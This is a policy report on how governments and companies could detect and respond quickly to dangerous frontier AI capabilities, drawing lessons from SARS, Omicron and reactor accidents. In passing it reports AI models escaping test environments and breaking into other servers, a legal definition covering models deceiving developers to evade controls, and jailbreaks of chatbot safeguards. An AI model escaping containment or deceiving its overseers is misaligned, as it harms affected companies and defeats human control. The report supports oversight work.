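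The enablers were largely the opposite of the bottlenecks. Health workers who suspected the disease sped up detection, and strong reporting lines sped up notification. The most common enabler of response was a coordination system already in place. These findings fit the idea that a feed of observations, a reporting channel, a convening rule and money save time. But the officials were explaining their own performance, and the study had no comparison group without these arrangements.

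The before-and-after comparison of Nigeria's outbreak fund is better evidence. The median response time fell from six days to two, though other improvements over the same period could have contributed.

Thai law requires health workers to report 13 dangerous diseases, including plague and Ebola, within three hours, and officials must investigate within 12. Notification was on time for 95 per cent of these events and the response for 99 per cent, both well above the national averages. Detection was on time for only 71 per cent, which was below average. These results are consistent with a reporting rule that speeds up the work after somebody recognizes the disease but does not help anyone recognize it. Officials would probably respond quickly to Ebola even without the law, so the rule does not explain all of the speed.

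### Other reasons for speed

A threat that resembles an earlier one should be easier to understand. Omicron caused the same gap in test results as Alpha, and government testers could reuse tests from other models on Kimi K3. SARS was unfamiliar, and proving its cause took a month. But resemblance helps only if somebody has kept the earlier measurements, which is one of a standing network's main jobs. Resemblance can also mislead people, as it did with influenza in December 2002.

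Responses to familiar diseases are not always fast either. In the five-country study, none of the ten outbreaks of measles, polio or yellow fever met all three targets, although these diseases are well known and have vaccines. The median outbreak took 16 days to detect and another 31 to complete the early response. Six of the 11 outbreaks of haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, met all three targets. These numbers are small, but they suggest that how much a disease alarms people may matter as much as how familiar it is.

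Ease of copying explains much of the difference in speed between fields. Programmers can copy a worm or a piece of source code in seconds, and many people can test it at once. The SARS laboratories had to move physical specimens, and the one in Rotterdam sent a car to Frankfurt overnight to fetch some. With a reactor accident, there is nothing to copy except the readings, which may stop when the power fails. But the wait for the coronavirus genome between 2 and 11 January 2020 ended because someone who had it decided to publish it, not because it had become easier to copy.

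Openness therefore explains more of the delays than ease of copying does. In 2003 Viet Nam reported its SARS outbreak promptly, asked WHO for help and became the first country to stop local transmission. In Beijing, by contrast, WHO's team estimated in mid-April that there might be 200 cases when the official count was 37. Four days later, China disclosed 339 more cases nationwide. A network can make openness easier by settling in advance who may share what, just as Botswana's laboratory already had a duty to report strange findings, but it cannot force a government or company to disclose what it has decided to keep secret.

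Wealth is a weaker explanation. South Africa and Botswana took much less time after the first known sample to notice Omicron than Britain took to notice Alpha, and Viet Nam contained SARS before Canada and Singapore did. The Independent Panel found that countries' pandemic preparedness scores bore no relation to how well they contained COVID-19. The United States had the highest overall score on one index. Containment also depends on politics and public trust, so this is only indirect evidence about characterization. Money for a specific purpose can help, as it did in Nigeria, and foreign funding supported some of the laboratories in southern Africa. But a country's total wealth is a poor guide to whether such money will be ready when an outbreak starts.

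### How far each claim holds

Experts can characterize a new threat within days without a standing network. The programmers who took apart the Morris worm had colleagues they trusted, but no agreed roles or emergency channel. SARS is a less clear example, because WHO built its new laboratory network from old contacts.

Networks probably save time. WHO's existing contacts let it recruit 11 laboratories in a weekend, and response time in Nigeria fell by four days after its fund began. Most of the saving seems to come after somebody recognizes the threat and before officials decide what to do. Networks save less time when nobody suspects a threat, and may save none when the holder of the specimen refuses to share it. It is uncertain how much time they save, because hardly anyone has measured response times before and after setting up a network.

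It is still unclear whether networks produce better answers. The SARS laboratories corrected their mistaken focus on paramyxoviruses within days, partly because several could test samples from the same patients with different methods. South Africa and Botswana confirmed each other's Omicron genomes. But the influenza network gave WHO false reassurance in December 2002. Nobody seems to have compared the first answers from networks and from improvised groups with what scientists later established. The cases suggest that networks catch errors when their members can check one another independently, and are more likely to miss a threat when all their members are looking for the same disease.

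## What frontier AI has and what it lacks

Developers are usually the first to learn what a new model can do, because they test it during training. In the United States they also largely decide whether anyone else finds out before release. Most reporting rules cover accidents and other harm, so they don't apply to surprising test results.

### A discovery on a Friday

In a hypothetical case, a large American developer tests an unreleased model on a Friday afternoon and finds that it gives far better advice on making dangerous viruses than anyone at the company expected. The model has followed its instructions and harmed nobody, and only the company's staff have used it.

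The safety team would probably look for a mistake first, as the laboratories in South Africa and Botswana did with Omicron. The team could repeat the test, check whether the answers had leaked into the training data and ask a virologist to review the model's advice. Most large developers have published policies that link dangerous abilities to stronger safeguards, so the team could also restrict access to the model that evening. The table shows whom the company would have to tell.

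| Rule or channel | Trigger | Timing | Does Friday's result qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | No general duty to report | None | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability, if the developer takes part | Up to 30 days' access before release to trusted partners | Probably not |
| California: incident report | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No |
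| California: risk summary | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Yes, eventually |
| EU: notice of a powerful model | Mainly the computing power used in training | Two weeks | No, but the company has probably given notice already |
| EU: incident report | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | No |
| US guidance of October 2026 | The model oversteps its limits, or nearly does | Voluntary | No |
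| Frontier Model Forum | A member chooses to share | Voluntary | Yes |

A 2023 executive order by President Biden required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump's June 2026 order is voluntary and defines the models it covers by their hacking ability, so a model that is skilled at virology but not at hacking might not qualify.

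California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (Counsel Stack). Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Friday's model has done none of these things, so the 15-day deadline does not apply. The law's separate 24-hour deadline does not apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents.

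The state would learn about the model more slowly. Large developers must send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, these summaries are due every three months, or at another reasonable interval that the developer specifies. If the company sent its last summary on Thursday, the next might arrive in March. Only officials with a specific need to know may read it. The office mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and SB 53 assigns it to receive reports about models but not to test them. A worried employee might alert the authorities sooner, since the law protects staff responsible for assessing such risks if they report a specific and substantial danger.

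The EU's AI Act identifies models that pose "systemic risk" mainly by the computing power used to train them. It presumes this risk above 10²⁵ training operations, and a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the Act's test. A company that planned to sell the model in Europe would probably have notified the Commission months earlier, before it knew anything about the model's skill in virology. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice have also agreed to provide a safety report, normally by the time a model goes on sale.

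An AI company can test its own model or hire outsiders to do so. The American and British government institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, need the company's permission to test it. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand access to a model and seek a fine if the developer refuses, but the EU AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

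Nobody outside the company knows about Friday's result, so no outsider can call experts together over it. If the company told CAISI, the centre could turn to TRAINS, its taskforce of government agencies, but no published rule requires TRAINS to meet.

The chain therefore stops with the company's managers. They might well phone CAISSI on Saturday, as Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered their unpublished findings on cryptography to the US government. But they could also wait for more tests, a lawyer's opinion or a rival's next release, and outsiders would find it hard to tell later how long the managers had waited.

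More of the rules would apply if, over the weekend, the model escaped from its test environment and broke into another company's servers. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed escapes of this kind that summer. Such an escape would count as a "control incident" under *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which uses "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. The guidance advises developers to coordinate with the victims, notify the government and share information publicly, but all of it is voluntary. California would require a report only if the escape had injured someone or met another part of the state's definition of a reportable incident.

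The victim might not have to tell the federal government either. Congress passed a law in 2022 that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the rule that puts it into effect was still waiting for White House review in November 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

### Which parts exist

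The table groups the main arrangements by the six things a standing network may supply. An arrangement marked "working" operates or has legal force, but might not work quickly.

| Part | Arrangement | Status | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady feed | Developers' own tests | Working | Results mostly stay private until release |
| Steady feed | California's reports | Working | Reports of harm, or periodic summaries |
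| Access | CAISSI and UK AISI agreements | Working | Voluntary |
| Access | EU power to demand access | Working | Weak before a model reaches the market |
| Baseline | Hacking tests | Working | Scores depend on how testers run the model |
| Baseline | US guidance on measuring help with dangerous tasks | Announced | Still a draft |
| Trust and permission | Frontier Model Forum | Working | Members only |
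| Trust and permission | CERT/CC's AI security team | Working | Covers security flaws and attacks |
| Convening rule | EU scientific panel | Working | Can alert the Commission but not compel it to act |
| Convening rule | US rule for calling experts together | Absent | No public trigger |
| Convening rule | China's emergency planning | Announced | Few public details on frontier models |
| Convening rule | US–China incident channel | Announced | No agreed threshold for using it |
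| Money and practice | Incident drills at developers | Announced | Recommended but voluntary |
| Money and practice | Reserve of outside experts | Absent | Proposed only |

The steady feed is strongest inside the companies, whose teams can test a model repeatedly as it trains and compare it with earlier versions. They are worse at monitoring what a model does during the tests. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, told Congress in October that companies relied almost entirely on other AI systems for this because there was too much data for people to read. According to Johnson, many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of escapes might have occurred over the summer.

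Little of this reaches the public. CalMatters (2025) reports that people cannot obtain California's incident reports through records requests, and that even the versions for legislators and the governor may omit trade secrets. The state will publish its first summary in 2027.

Public counts of AI incidents are a poor substitute because they use different definitions. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) cites 362 incidents in 2025 from Stanford's AI Index and 1,664 cases of out-of-control AI up to August 2026 from CLTR, a British policy centre. These figures cannot show a trend, and neither count is designed to record improvements in a model's virology skills.

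NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, has the same gap in its work on AI incidents. In 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan asked NIST to help bring AI into the standards and equipment of incident response teams, including the portable kits they take to an emergency. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, May 2026) proposes sorting incidents into attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model, and harm from an AI system's misuse or malfunction, such as a criminal using a model to help build a bioweapon. Friday's result fits neither category, because nobody has attacked the model and it has caused no harm.

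More than 400 people attended the workshop where they presented this. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists information sharing and the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as future work. NIST could add a category for unexpected abilities, so that a developer who finds one has an agreed name for it and an office to call.

### Sharing between companies

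The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to covering Friday's discovery. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to share certain safety information with one another. Slides from the NIST workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), list three kinds:

- weaknesses in models, such as ways to get round their safeguards;
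- threats to models, such as signs of an attempted theft;
- "capabilities of concern" that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or advanced hacking.

A member could therefore warn the other companies about Friday's result, and they could check whether their own models had the same ability. This is similar to Botswana and South Africa comparing their Omicron genomes, except that each company would be testing a different model. If several companies found the same jump, a fault in one company's test would be a less likely explanation.

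But the forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, and warning competitors does not inform government officials. The slides advise against designing information sharing so that it accidentally triggers a duty to report. This is reasonable, because companies will share fewer early suspicions if they expect each one to become a legal filing. It also means that several companies could know about a dangerous ability for weeks before any government did. One remedy would be for the companies to tell CAISSI once two of them have confirmed the result.

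CERT/CC, the coordination centre set up after the 1988 worm, has had a team for AI security since 2023. In April 2025 it published a note on two methods that got round the safeguards of several companies' chatbots, a problem much like a flaw in many makers' Wi-Fi equipment. The team is useful when somebody finds a weakness in an AI system. But a model that has become good at virology has no flaw for its maker to fix, and a computer security centre would need biologists to judge how dangerous the model was.

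### Who can raise an alarm

The EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model, and may appoint outside experts to help. This arrangement is stronger than the one WHO's panel on virus variants had in 2021, because the experts can start the process themselves.

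The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but it still needs a reason to suspect a problem and has to know what to ask for. After the Friday discovery, the first hint might come from an employee, another company or a surprising result after release, so the panel is more likely to help with a model that Europeans can already use.

China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, includes AI among the risks authorities should prepare for. The country also already has a system for reporting serious network security incidents within hours. Officials could use these channels in an AI emergency, and those at the local level already know them from other kinds of disaster. But the public documents do not make clear who would test an unreleased Chinese model or what result would count as an emergency. China's handling of the coronavirus genome in January 2020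 shows that a government with capable laboratories and clear lines of command can use them to hold information back.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews, quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, one about "SI incidents" and the other about "AI incidents". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries also started a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which was to meet by November.

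The channel may partly be a response to an averted incident at sea. According to Huxiu, which cites CNN, an American military analyst used a chatbot that spring to produce a report that wrongly concluded a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off to help board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. Neither government has linked the incident to the agreement, and Huxiu infers the connection from the dates.

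Late in September the channel was still only a concept. According to Huxiu, it was unclear who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security, and whether one side alone can set the threshold for a notice. The 1986 nuclear convention left much to the judgement of the country that had the accident, but it at least listed the facts to send. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

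A hotline is also little use if the people at each end have never spoken. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the two governments should get used to talking before they need to. Regular test calls and a short list of facts to include in each notice would be an easy start. Even with a good channel, China would probably not hear about Friday's discovery, because the American government would have to know about it and decide to tell its main rival.

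### Experts on call

CAISSI would need people who understand both the model and the dangerous field, and it has few staff of its own. LawAI, a legal research institute, published a plan for finding such people in November 2025, called *Building AI Surge Capacity*. Even the government's expedited ways of hiring routinely take three to six months. The plan examines three of them:

- Exchanges under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act let the government share the cost with a person's employer, but exclude for-profit companies, where many of the experts work.
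- Appointments as an expert or consultant are open to company staff, but these people cannot do work that regular employees already do.
- Schedule A appointments, which skip parts of normal hiring, allow a wider range of work but no cost sharing, so the expert may take a large pay cut.

Security clearances can take even longer. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and access to the most sensitive material can take six months to over a year. According to the plan, many AI experts in America are not citizens and so cannot get a clearance.

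If hiring and clearance both begin on the Monday after the discovery and run at the same time, an expert who needs the highest clearance could start work in June at the earliest. If open-weight models catch up within the four to seven months that UK AISI estimates for hacking, a model with similar skills might be freely available by then.

LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear specialists in advance, train them together and call them up for short periods, with job protection like that of military reservists. With such a corps, CAISI could phone a virologist and two model testers on a Saturday, and they would already have worked together in an exercise. A cheaper option is a "zero-hour" contract, which pays experts a retainer to be available at once. LawAI also recommends that agencies list the experts they already employ, a step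 that needs no new law.

Companies may refuse to release their best people in a crisis because they will need them too. A reserve would also not solve the access problem, since the reservists could be ready on Saturday and still have to wait for the developer to invite them in.

Conflicts of interest are a serious objection to the reserve. Many of the people who know frontier models best own shares or stock options in the companies that make them. A reservist from a rival company could learn trade secrets or exaggerate the danger, and one from the developer could play it down. Federal rules may require experts to sell such holdings or stay out of the case, and few would sell for two weeks' work.

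Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would remove much of the expertise, so it would be better to divide the work. Company staff could explain how the model works and how to get the most out of it, while academics and national laboratory scientists with no stake in the outcome judge how dangerous it is. CAISSI could decide before an emergency who must step aside, and it could publish each member's interests. The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice results could publish their reasoning, a safeguard that a secret assessment would still lack.

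LawAI argues that hundreds of permanent specialists at competitive salaries would be too expensive for the government and probably impossible under its pay limits. Suppose the reserve has 200 members who each train for two weeks a year, and a specialist costs $400,000 a year. The training would take about 7.7 years of work in total (200 × 2/52) and cost about $3.1 million. Employing all 200 permanently would cost $80 million a year, more than five times the American testing centre's budget for 2026. Clearances, retainers and administration would add to the reserve's cost, but it would still be far cheaper than permanent staff.

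Quiet periods are a bigger problem for skills than for budgets, because a specialist who last saw a frontier model two years ago may be out of date. The influenza network solved this with routine work, and reservists could do the same by helping with ordinary tests of new models, which companies now release often enough to provide plenty of practice.

### Planning the responses

Officials in a permanent AI emergency preparedness unit would follow AI progress, write plans and rehearse them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024), which LawAI cites, examines how well the US government could handle three crises: a model escaping human control, a foreign power stealing a model, and users bypassing a released model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. Friday's case would come earlier than any of these, when officials have the most options but also the least evidence.

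Such a unit might prepare for the wrong crisis, as Britain did by planning for influenza. It can reduce that risk by focusing on tasks that almost every AI emergency would involve, such as reaching a developer at night, finding a secure place to run a model and deciding who tells the president. Without access to models, though, it would spend its time refining plans for events it might hear about late.

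The companies and agencies could also share their response plans before an emergency. The October guidance recommends that developers run drills and write a policy on what they will do in defined scenarios. If the virology company showed its plan to CAISSI, the two might discover that each expected the other to warn the rest of the industry. They could correct this in an afternoon beforehand, but during an emergency the misunderstanding might delay the response by several days. Such an exchange would resemble the advance commitments to notify and coordinate that Mengesha found in nuclear safety and pandemic planning.

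The most useful parts are not very sensitive, though developers may worry that rivals or attackers would learn from the plans. CAISSI mainly needs to know whom to phone, who can restrict the model, how soon testers could start and which results would lead the developer to call. The developer could keep its security measures and exact test questions private.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more direct answer to the Friday problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for legislation that would put evaluators inside frontier AI companies, along with mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. An evaluator inside the company could see the result on Friday afternoon, before managers decided whether to tell anyone. If the law also required the evaluator to report it, the result would reach people outside the company.

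The United States already does something similar with nuclear reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants and moves them after at most seven years so they do not become too close to the staff. The IAEA's experience in Ukraine is also encouraging, because its staff at Zaporizhzhia could inspect damage themselves instead of repeating what others told them.

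This arrangement also helps with secrecy, because the company does not have to send the model or its test questions anywhere. The evaluator could tell the government how dangerous the model is without passing on any instructions it produced for making a virus. The public might learn only that the company had delayed a release after a serious result in biology. But an evaluator who depends on the company for computers, passwords and explanations may see only what its staff choose to show. The law would have to guarantee access to the raw results and protect the evaluator's pay and job from the company's influence.

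Critics quoted by Johnson complain that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies do not use established security firms. The October guidance encourages companies to work with independent auditors. Security firms would be well suited to investigating an escape from a test environment, but most have little experience in judging advice on virology. Two discoveries in the same week could also exhaust a small pool of evaluators.

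### Dangers without agreed measures

Evaluators need a baseline to report a jump in ability, and they have less of one in biology and chemistry than in hacking. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has called for a standards body for frontier AI. Such a body could help by agreeing on tests and keeping old results comparable, as FIRST does with severity scores for software flaws.

For many dangers, the important measure is uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with a model than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduces draft US guidance on measuring it. Uplift is hard to measure in a weekend because testers need to recruit people, divide them into two groups and give them time to work.

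The answer may also be imprecise. Suppose 10 of 50 people succeed at a harmless laboratory task without the model, and 20 of another 50 succeed with it. The model appears to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, but with groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be from 2 to 38 points. An effect of 2 points might call for little change, while one of 38 points could justify delaying the release.

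Critics can therefore object that a standing network would only bring experts together sooner to disagree, and in some fields that is probably true today. But the first decision after Friday's discovery would be whether to withhold the model while testing continues, which requires less precision than deciding whether to ban it. Virologists could read the model's answers over the weekend and judge whether they contained steps that novices usually get wrong. They could state low confidence, as WHO's rapid risk assessment method allows, and revise their judgement when a proper study was finished.

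Creating the missing baseline during an emergency would be difficult. Testers may be able to rerun old models if the companies have kept them, but the human volunteers would be different and might have learned a lot from newer models. Small uplift studies, repeated with each major release, would help even before anyone agrees on the best method.
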